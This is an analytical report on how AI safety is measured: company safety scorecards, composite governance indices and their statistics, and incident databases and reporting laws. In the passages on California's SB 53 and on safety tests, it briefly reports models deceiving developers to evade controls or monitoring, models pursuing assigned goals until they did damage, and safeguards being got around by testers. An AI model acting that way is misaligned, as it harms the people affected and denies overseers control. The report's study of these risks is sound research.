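The reviewers' standards are supposed to be fixed, but some grades suggest some drift. OpenAI last updated its safety framework in April 2025, before the 2025 panel began grading. Its grade for safety frameworks still rose from C in 2025 to C+ in 2026, apparently for the same document. The 2025 edition praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk. In 2026 no company had run such trials on the model the panel assessed, yet Anthropic's grade for risk assessment stayed at C+.

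All four companies that weakened their pause promises have higher grades for safety frameworks than in 2025. Google DeepMind rose from D+ to C and Meta from D+ to C-. The frameworks have become more detailed in other ways, which may explain part of the rise. Anthropic, for example, now promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures. The grades alone don't show that the companies retreated on the promise the 2026 panel considered most important.

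The institute compares its scores with those in its Winter 2025 edition. This comparison is sounder than one with July 2025 because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over and the panel barely changed. Since the Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen by at least one grade and only Meta has risen. Compared with July 2025, six of the seven companies that appear in both editions have higher scores. Whether the industry seems to be improving depends on which edition is used as the baseline.

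### Disclosure and conduct

The most serious objection to these scores is that they reward companies for publishing information, not for behaving safely. Salesforce publicly reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but still got a no on the White House checklist, because it had not shown that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security. A company that did less testing but described it better could have got a yes.

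The researchers argue in their defence that one aim of the commitments was to increase public trust, which companies can't earn with promises nobody can check. They recommend that companies publish how they meet each commitment, in a form outsiders can verify. Their argument is a good one for the seven questions on public reporting, because publishing is what the companies promised to do.

That answer is weaker for protecting model weights. The researchers accept that describing security measures in full could help attackers, but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could disclose as much. This shows that they could say more, but not that their weights are unprotected. The 17% average is therefore poor evidence about how easy it would be to steal a model.

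The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, left out the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The institute acknowledges in its report that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. But it also uses evidence that companies do not control, such as safety tests by outside groups, court cases and investigative journalism.

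That evidence matters most in the "current harms" domain. xAI got an F there after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors. Reviewers also cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to users' suicides. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- in this domain and Meta got a D-, although Meta ranks above both overall. Even here, four of the nine indicators are benchmark scores, which measure how a model responds to test questions, not how many people it harms. The institute treats benchmark results as a minimum and says the domain probably understates real harm.

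Disclosure still counts for a lot. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, or perhaps reviewers had less evidence to credit for the others. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. This records a company's position on policy, and a company that doesn't hold that position could still run excellent safety tests.

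A high score is generally better evidence of a company's actual safety practices than a low score. A company that scores well has usually documented specific tests, policies or safeguards, and its staff or journalists could expose a false account. A low score may mean that the company does little, or that it does a lot without disclosing it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index largely avoids this problem because it scores only what companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover what went into building a model, such as data and computing power, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Harder questions or the addition of more secretive companies can also lower the average, so the drop is not a reliable measure of lost openness, and it does not mean that models became less safe.

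### Objections from the companies

Mistral, the French developer that came last in the 2026 index, argued in a statement to Axios that the scoring method penalises open models like its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its model weights, so businesses that use them can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need. It also told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the framework does not suit how it develops models.

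The objection has some merit. One indicator scores developers on whether they prevent customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. A developer of open models also can't withdraw a dangerous model or monitor how people use every copy.

But openness does not explain most of Mistral's grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish open models, and all ranked higher. A company that releases open weights can still test for dangerous abilities, protect whistleblowers and publish a safety framework. Meta's framework covers open releases and assumes that attackers will retrain the model. Mistral has signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under which companies agree to set risk thresholds and explain what they will do if a model crosses them, but it has published no framework of its own.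 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

Chinese companies could object that the index rewards voluntary self-governance, which is less common in China, where the government already regulates AI. The 2025 edition acknowledged this. In 2026 the institute gave reviewers summaries of the relevant Chinese rules. The reviewers then gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit, but the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. This comes close to grading companies on their home country's laws, though the same reasoning did little to help Mistral, which is subject to EU law.

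Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might well have graded more generously, especially on existential safety, where six of the nine companies failed. Leaving out that domain would raise Anthropic's overall score to about 2.9 but would not change the order of the top four companies.

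## How much do the scores depend on how the index is built?

A country's rank can depend heavily on index makers' choices that have nothing to do with its policies. China ranks 42nd in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, but other reasonable ways of combining the same evidence could have placed it anywhere from 40th to 72nd.

### The choices behind a score

The OECD handbook on composite indicators breaks the work into ten steps:

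1. Define what the index should measure.
2. Choose the indicators.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Check how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how far the results depend on the earlier choices.
8. Go back to the indicators to see what drives each country's score.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results.

Missing data are a problem because few datasets cover every country. Of the 15 existing statistics in the Global Index on Responsible AI, Palestine lacks eight and Kosovo seven. Adeleke and colleagues estimate most missing values from the average for countries in the same region and income group. When auditors recalculated the ranking without these estimates, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved ten or more places, though most countries moved little. Leaving the gaps and averaging the remaining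 indicators also involves an assumption, that the country would have scored the same average on the missing ones.

Estimates from similar countries work badly when a value is missing because of what it would have shown. In the handbook's example, people with high incomes are less willing to report them in a survey, and no statistical test can detect this. A government that suppresses trade unions may keep out the researchers who would record the suppression. Using the regional average would then give that government too high a score.

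Normalisation puts the indicators on a common scale. Adeleke and colleagues score their 15 existing statistics by the min-max method, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. One extreme value can push the other scores close together. If nine countries have between 10 and 20 secure internet servers per million people and a tenth has 1,000, the nine all score about 1 or less. Ranking the countries would spread them out evenly but not show how far ahead the leader is. Adeleke and colleagues checked their statistics for extreme values and found none that needed correcting.

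The handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements". Most indices use equal weights, but these often aren't neutral. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) explains that Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index averages the indicators within each of ten dimensions, then the dimensions within each of three pillars, then the pillars. The "vision" dimension has only one indicator, whether the country has a national AI strategy, so that indicator makes up a twelfth of the total score. Data protection law shares its dimension with four other indicators and makes up a sixtieth. Publishing an AI strategy therefore counts five times as much as having a data protection law.

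The grid in the Global Index on Responsible AI has the same effect. The share of electricity from low-carbon sources counts for 3% of a country's score and cybersecurity counts for 1.2%, because the electricity indicator shares its grid cell with one other indicator and the cybersecurity indicator shares its cell with four.

The handbook shows how much weights can matter by ranking 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index with five weighting methods. Finland came first or joint first with all five. Norway came 5th when each country received the weights that favoured it most, 12th with equal weights and 16th when experts compared the indicators in pairs. South Korea came 5th with equal weights and 2nd with the experts' weights, which gave almost half of the total to technology exports and science students, where Korea does well.

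### When a high score makes up for a low one

Averaging lets a strong result in one area make up for a weak one in another, which statisticians call compensation. Here are two invented countries in an index with two equally weighted pillars:

| | Rules | Enforcement | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean adds the two scores and halves the sum, which gives both countries 50. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the square root, which gives country A √(90 × 10) = 30 and country B √(50 × 50) = 50.

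The choice of mean also affects how much a government raises its score by improving enforcement or rules. With an arithmetic mean, country A gains five points whether it raises enforcement from 10 to 20 or rules from 90 to 100. With a geometric mean, it gains about 12 points by raising enforcement and fewer than two by raising rules.

In an arithmetic mean, the weights determine how many points in one area make up for a point lost in another. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, a country can make up for ten lost points on AI policy by gaining 20 on enabling conditions or 60 on civil society. The handbook warns against reading weights as measures of importance, which is how most people would read civil society's weight of 10%.

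Which mean is better depends on whether the parts can replace one another. Rules and enforcement mostly can't, since a statute that nobody enforces may change very little, and this is a good argument for the geometric mean. The main argument against it is that a 0 in one pillar makes the whole score 0, so a country could score 0 just because a researcher failed to find its only enforcement report.

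The handbook recommends neither mean when no score on one indicator, however high, should make up for a low score on another. An index can instead compare countries two at a time and add up the weights of the indicators on which each is ahead. A country then gets no extra credit for being far ahead on any one indicator.

### How far the ranking moves

Auditors tested the Global Index on Responsible AI by recalculating its ranking with 47 models, using an adapted version of a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Daniela Benavente, one of the index's authors, also co-wrote the guide to that tool. Forty-two of the models cover every combination of seven ways of normalising, two kinds of mean and three sets of pillar weights (the index's own, equal weights, and random weights within a fixed range). The other five use ranks or comparisons between pairs of countries.

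Adeleke and colleagues publish an interval for each country, showing how high and how low it ranked:

| Country | Rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31 to 62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 to 135 |

These intervals come from only the 15 linear models out of the 47. The linear models use an arithmetic mean and a normalisation method that keeps the gaps between countries in proportion. The team also dropped each country's highest and lowest rank, leaving 13 ranks per country. Even so, only 32.6% of countries moved five places or fewer, and about a third moved more than ten.

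China's official rank is near the top of its interval, while South Africa's is near the bottom. Equal weights may explain this, since they cut AI policy from 60% of the score to a third and raise civil society from 10% to a third. A country with 70 for AI policy, 10 for civil society and 40 for enabling conditions scores 55 with the index's weights and 40 with equal weights. A country with 40, 70 and 60 scores 49 with the index's weights and 57 with equal weights, so it overtakes the first. This could explain the two countries' positions if China scores well on policy and badly on civil society, and South Africa does the reverse.

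The published intervals leave out the geometric models, which disturbed the ranking badly, and more than anything else the auditors tried. This happened even though the auditors had softened the models' penalty for uneven scores. They added 50 to every pillar score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterwards, so that a single zero would not wipe out the total. Country A, with scores of 90 and 10, would then get √(140 × 60) − 50, or about 42, instead of 30.

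Adeleke and colleagues explain that AI governance is so new that many countries have zeros or very uneven scores, which sharply lower a geometric mean. They also wanted intervals that are easy to interpret and consistent with the index's own method. That is reasonable if a strong pillar can make up for a weak one, but readers who don't accept this should assume that the published intervals are too narrow.

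The auditors concluded that the index is reliable and that its instability affects a few countries, mostly in the middle of the table. But two-thirds of countries moved more than five places, which is more than a few. The ranking holds up well at both ends, and no single indicator matters much. Removing the most influential one, low-carbon electricity, shifted countries by 34 places in total, an average of a quarter of a place each.

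A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. According to the handbook, passing these tests does not make an index sensible, and the hardest part is getting the underlying theory right.

### Reliability and validity

The auditors used "reliable" to mean that the results don't change much with the method. In measurement theory, reliability is whether different scorers with the same evidence would give the same score, and validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. A count of how often the word "algorithm" appears in a country's statutes would be very reliable, because any two people would get the same number, but it would have almost no validity as a measure of how well the country governs AI.

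Nobody knows how reliable most governance scores are. The reviewers of the Global Index on Responsible AI probably catch many mistakes, but they see the original answers, so their approval does not show that a second researcher working independently would have given the same answers. Adeleke and colleagues give no figure for agreement between independent scorers.

The two researchers who applied the White House checklist for companies agreed 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A company's total should be more reliable than any single answer, because random mistakes on 30 questions partly cancel out.

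One test of validity is whether indices meant to measure the same thing agree. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.33 between seven indices, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. But the seven include measures of research output and digital infrastructure, which we wouldn't expect to track governance closely.

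His comparison of the indices' governance components is more useful. The table shows how closely each matched the governance component of the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI.

| Component | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights: governance and ethics | 0.79 |
| IMF: regulation and ethics | 0.78 |
| Tortoise: government strategy | 0.54 |
| AGILE: governance instruments | 0.54 |
| AGILE: governance effectiveness | 0.32 |
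| AGILE: governance environment | −0.32 |

Levy Yeyati writes that the Global Index on Responsible AI barely correlates with the others, which is hard to reconcile with the first two rows. The correlations with AGILE are much weaker. They cover at most 40 countries, and correlations are often lower in a smaller, more similar group, but the two indices also seem to be based on different definitions of governance. Even within AGILE, governance environment and governance instruments are negatively correlated (−0.34).

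Levy Yeyati calculated these correlations for scores but not for ranks. The ranks he lists also differ widely between indexes. China ranked first of 40 countries in AGILE but 32nd of 138 in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. India ranked 34th in AGILE and 25th in the Global Index. AGILE has a separate pillar for how developed a country's AI is, which probably helps China.

Two indices can agree closely because they share indicators, so agreement doesn't prove that either is valid. The overall scores from Oxford Insights and the IMF have a correlation of 0.93, but both indices include internet access, mobile subscriptions and government effectiveness, according to Puerta Pereira's lists of their indicators. Richer countries tend to do better on all three. Levy Yeyati found that income per head, together with whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean, accounts for 36% of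 the variation in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. He estimates that a country with twice the income per head scores five to six points higher. Part of that difference is due to wealth itself, though part may reflect better governance, since regulators cost money.

### Using a score to explain harm

Researchers who want to know whether governance reduces harm might run a regression on the scores to estimate how much harm changes with each extra point. This assumes that every point has the same effect, however a country earned it. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, a country gains a little under 3 points by making its frameworks binding on all 17 policy topics, and about the same by holding one new workshop on each of eight or nine topics. Moving from the dirtiest electricity supply in the index to the cleanest adds 3 points. There is no reason to expect these three changes to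 have the same effect on fraud with cloned voices.

A single score also can't show which part of governance works. If a legal right to compensation greatly reduced discrimination by automated systems and nothing else in the index had any effect, a study of total scores could easily find nothing, because access to redress makes up only 3% of the score. If a study did find less harm in high-scoring countries, a government still wouldn't know whether to copy their compensation rules or their AI literacy courses. Researchers could test the 37 indicators one at a time, but at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two would seem to matter by chance even if none had any effect.

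Random error in the scores causes a different problem, called attenuation bias, which makes governance look less effective than it is. A country's score can be thought of as its true level of governance plus an error, perhaps because a researcher missed a document or read a vague clause generously. Reliability can then be written as a number between 0 and 1:

Reliability = variance of true levels ÷ (variance of true levels + variance of errors)

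Variance measures how widely a set of values is spread. If the errors are unrelated to the true levels and to harm, a simple regression gives, on average:

Estimated effect = reliability × true effect

For example, if every ten points of true governance prevent two frauds a year per 100,000 people, the true effect is −2. If the errors vary as much as the true levels do, reliability is 0.5. Some countries that score 60 have a true level of 50, and their fraud rates match that level. On average, countries that score ten points higher are only five points better governed, so the regression shows an effect of −1.

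Adding more countries doesn't fix this, because it only makes the researchers more certain of the wrong answer. Adjusting for income, which any serious study would do, makes it worse. Income accounts for part of the real differences in governance but none of the random error, so the error becomes a larger share of what is left. If R² is the share of the variation in scores that the adjustment explains, the formula becomes:

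Estimated effect = true effect × (reliability − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

If the index has a reliability of 0.5, and income and region explain 36% of the variance in its scores, as Levy Yeyati found, then a true effect of −2 would appear as about −0.44 after controlling for both. Researchers could easily mistake that for no effect.

In the simple case, researchers who know an index's reliability can recover the true effect by dividing the estimated effect by the reliability. If no reliability figure is published, they have to guess it, and an estimate of −1 could mean a true effect of −1.25 (if reliability is 0.8) or −2 (if it is 0.5).

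The correction also fails if the errors aren't random. Governments that publish a lot get higher scores because researchers can find their policies, and journalists in open countries are more likely to uncover harm from AI. Good governance could then appear to go with more harm, and dividing by the reliability would exaggerate the mistake.

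## How is harm from AI counted?

No government keeps a full record of the harm that AI systems cause. Most published counts come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), an open collection launched in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both rely mainly on news reports.

### What gets into the databases

People submit cases to the AIID, such as an article about a man whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty face match, and human editors decide which ones belong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, and held 1,460 incidents. The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system, so the database can include unproven cases and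 cases where no harm occurred.

AIM is largely automatic. Software takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. To count as an incident, an event must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
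- harm to property, communities or the environment.

AIM classes an event that could plausibly have led to harm as a hazard, so a near miss can be an incident in the AIID but only a hazard in AIM. By mid-2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. According to Stanford HAI, AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded in the whole of 2025.

AIM's total is larger partly because it counts some events more than once. Its software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a death, the inquest and the family's lawsuit can become three entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

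The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its annual total counts each entry as one, even though a single entry can cover thousands of people. The same search there found 2 incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Of those 12, three were safety tests of chatbots and one was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Largely because of that entry and one other, the estimated number of harmful events for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025.

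Before a case reaches either database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to someone who publishes it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If each of these six steps removed half of the remaining cases, one in 64 would appear.

Some cases are far more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot that produces something shocking in English and goes viral will almost certainly be included. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. AIM's software reads many languages, which helps, but it can only find cases that the news has reported.

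### The denominator problem

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, a rise of 55%. This does not show that AI became more dangerous, because the count depends on three things:

Recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues that a count of reported harm is "uninterpretable" without a denominator, the amount of AI use. If reported harm doubles, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting failures more often, or twice as many people may be using AI.

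The table shows what the AIID's figures would mean under different assumptions. None of the assumptions is an estimate.

| Assumption | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded incidents) | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| Use doubled: recorded incidents per unit of 2024 use | 233 | 181 | −22% |
| Share recorded rose from 20% to 35%: true incidents | 1,165 | 1,034 | −11% |
| Both of these: true incidents per unit of 2024 use | 1,165 | 517 | −56% |
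| Share recorded fell from 35% to 20%: true incidents | 666 | 1,810 | +172% |

The AI Incident Database's editors keep adding cases from past years, so a later edition of the same chart may show a different rise in the raw figures.

Santoro considers autonomous vehicles the one area of AI where the problem largely disappears. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. The natural denominator is miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to compare two years:

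| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 |

Crashes nearly doubled, but the cars drove more than three times as far, so the rate fell by about 42%.

Even here, the mileage used to calculate the crash rate is less certain than Santoro suggests. The crash figures come from mandatory reports, but the 2025 mileage is an estimate based on announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled up using its share of all autonomous driving. Mengesha and colleagues used the average of two measures of that share, 49% and 68%. If the true share was 68%, the 2025 rate was about 7.5 crashes per million miles, and if it was 49%, the rate was about 4.4. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion that the rate fell still holds, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

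Most other uses of AI have no equivalent of a mileage figure. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but employers do not have to disclose when AI helped to reject someone, so nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects. For deepfakes, it isn't clear whether the denominator should be the number of fake videos made, the number of people who saw one, or the number of situations in which one could do damage.

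Hospitals keep better records, but they too would have to choose a denominator for the harm rate. Suppose 20 patients in a hospital suffer harm after AI contributed to their care. The hospital had 10,000 patient stays in which an AI system was running, doctors responded to 30,000 AI recommendations, and the systems produced 2 million outputs, most of which no doctor saw. The harm rate is then 1 in 500 stays, 1 in 1,500 recommendations or 1 in 100,000 outputs. A software vendor would probably prefer the last rate because it is the lowest. Santoro adds that none of these rates shows whether AI caused the harm, because some of those patients might have fared just as badly without it.

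Surveys avoid part of the problem because the researchers know how many people they asked. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations that had incidents, though, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents seem to have become more frequent in affected organisations without spreading to more of them. But a survey of managers misses harm they never hear about and most harm outside the workplace.

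### Sorting harms by direction

Santoro encountered the denominator problem while advising a project by the AIID, the research group MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Arcadia Impact. He said the project aimed to sort types of incident into phases, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic. The framework that Mengesha and colleagues published later in 2026 drops the phases and classifies each type of harm by whether exposure (the opportunity for the harm to occur) and harm per exposure are rising or falling.

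| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The analyst first writes a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available. A direct count is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate and labels the harm "unclassifiable".

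Mengesha and colleagues applied this to Americans who turn to chatbots while thinking about suicide or self-harm. For exposure, they took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations showing signs of suicidal planning, and multiplied it by the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. For harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly, and estimated 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations with a bad response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, so the result was "mitigating".

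The rate can therefore fall while harm rises greatly, as in this case, where the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds. The framework's developers warn that a category does not show the scale of the harm and that nobody should read it without the underlying numbers.

The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, and its models may do better on ordinary ones, in which case both harm figures are too high. The calculation assumes that every other company's chatbot behaves like ChatGPT and that the share of bad responses did not change between January 2024 and July 2025. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, the probability of "mitigating" was only 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". For autonomous vehicles, the probability of "mitigating" was 91%.

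The numbers are not enough to show that existing safeguards are working, although "mitigating" has been interpreted that way. For instance, autonomous cars would have fewer crashes per mile if companies sent more of them onto motorways, even if the software and the rules stayed the same.

Deliberate attacks are the hardest to classify because attackers don't disclose how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues examined cyberattacks on large financial firms using Verizon's annual reports on data breaches. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mostly to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Between 87% and 96% of the recorded incidents at large firms were successful breaches, probably because firms have little reason to report attacks they fend off. The result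 was "unclassifiable", as it was for deepfake scams.

### How governance changes the count

A law that reduces harm from AI can also increase the number of recorded cases. Suppose that AI harms 1,000 people a year in a country and 20% of the cases are recorded, for a count of 200. The government then passes a law that prevents 30% of the harm and requires companies to report the rest. If the share recorded rises to 50%, the next year's count is 350 out of 700 cases, an increase of 75% even though harm fell. Any study that compares incident counts before and after such a law, or between countries with and without one, would make the law look harmful.

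Fear of lawsuits, by contrast, discourages companies from recording harm. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident databases alongside it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he thinks this did not happen because plaintiffs must establish a harm to win damages, and their lawyers would ask a court to make a company hand over any honest account of what went wrong. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Instead of incident databases, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which record some of the same events without calling them harm.

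McGregor bases his explanation on his experience, not on a measurement of how much companies hold back. Lawsuits can also increase the public count, because the AIID draws on court filings and newspapers report on lawsuits. Many of the chatbot entries in AIM were about litigation. A country that makes it easier to sue could therefore end up with more incidents in the news and fewer in companies' own files.

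Other industries have found ways to reduce the conflict between learning from accidents and punishing those responsible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that few reporting systems try to do both, because people do not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, such as pilots and technicians.

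Aviation also shows why it helps to know what share of events get reported. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the agency's systems. At that rate, 1,000 recorded collisions imply about 1,100 actual ones. No comparable figure exists for AI incidents as a whole.

### Who has to report

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but the duties are narrow and the EU has postponed the effect of its broadest one. In April 2026 Santoro expected the AI Act's incident-reporting rules to take effect that August, but in June the European Parliament and the Council changed the timetable by adopting amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

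| Law | Who reports | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Applies since August 2025; models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Applies since August 2026 on paper, but the rules on which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
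| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | In force as of mid-2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The same incidents as in California | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The amended *Article 113* of the AI Act keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only the parts of the Act that define and regulate high-risk systems. The reporting duty in Article 73 is not delayed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the definition of those systems applies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the definition will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. As of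 July 2026, the Commission had not published its final guidance on reporting under Article 73.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what the laws cover. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that has led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. Companies have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

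In California a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

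The last of these can occur without hurting anyone. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but legislators replaced it with California's definition.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the terms and open a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary reports. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because governments already collect this kind of data and companies are less resistant to reporting it. Since 2023, China has required AI companies to report illegal content to the government, but this covers what chatbots say more than the harm they cause.

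These reporting requirements are unlikely to improve public counts much. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU law nor the state laws require authorities to publish individual reports, and that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them.

### Harm too rare to count

Counts are almost useless for measuring the harm that worries some governments most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands of people. Suppose the risk of such a catastrophe is 2% a year and a new rule halves it. The chance of ten years without one rises from 82% to 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the rule worked. It would not even show that the risk had been low, since a risk of 26% a year still leaves a 5% chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

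Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because AI changes so quickly that ten years of experience with older models would reveal little about the next one. Incident totals also count a catastrophe as just one incident, so an attack that killed 10,000 people would have raised the AIID's total for 2025 from 362 to 363.

Researchers therefore need to count something that happens more often than catastrophes and rises and falls with the risk of them, and near misses are the most natural candidate. In aviation, two aircraft passing dangerously close is informative because the same error with worse luck would have caused a collision. It is much harder to tell which AI failures are near misses. A model that deceives its developer might be close to escaping control or might just have a harmless quirk, and there have been no AI catastrophes to check against.

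The data on near misses are also poor. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI. Often only the developer can see a near miss, and automated monitoring does not catch everything. In one study they cite, people reported 38% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, and automated monitors found the rest. A count of near misses would have the same kind of reporting bias as a count of harm, and probably more of it, because a near miss has no victim to complain.

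Researchers who test a model's safety know exactly how many requests they made, so they can calculate how often it fails. They can also repeat the test on every new model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced one such test on 1 December 2026. It measures how often models refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how often they answer similar but harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the best score.

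But a refusal doesn't always prevent an injury, because the person might ask a different model, find the information elsewhere, or never have meant to act on it. A test of refusals would also miss incidents like the recent ones Artificial Analysis mentions, in which models pursued an assigned goal so persistently that they did damage. Stanford HAI reports that several models earned "good" or "very good" ratings on a safety benchmark in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. Even an accurate test measures something closer to harm per use than total harm. In the chatbot example, OpenAI's test results improved during 2025 while the estimated number of bad responses went up.

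Expert forecasts can address catastrophes directly, but they have the weakest known link to actual harm. Mengesha and colleagues use them only when no quantitative source supports even a rough estimate. By their standard, a panel should give no answer if its members put the annual risk anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, because that is a 200-fold range. The average estimate from such a panel depends heavily on who is on it. Forecasters can build a track record on common events, such as next year's crashes per million miles, but that skill may not carry over to events that have never happened.

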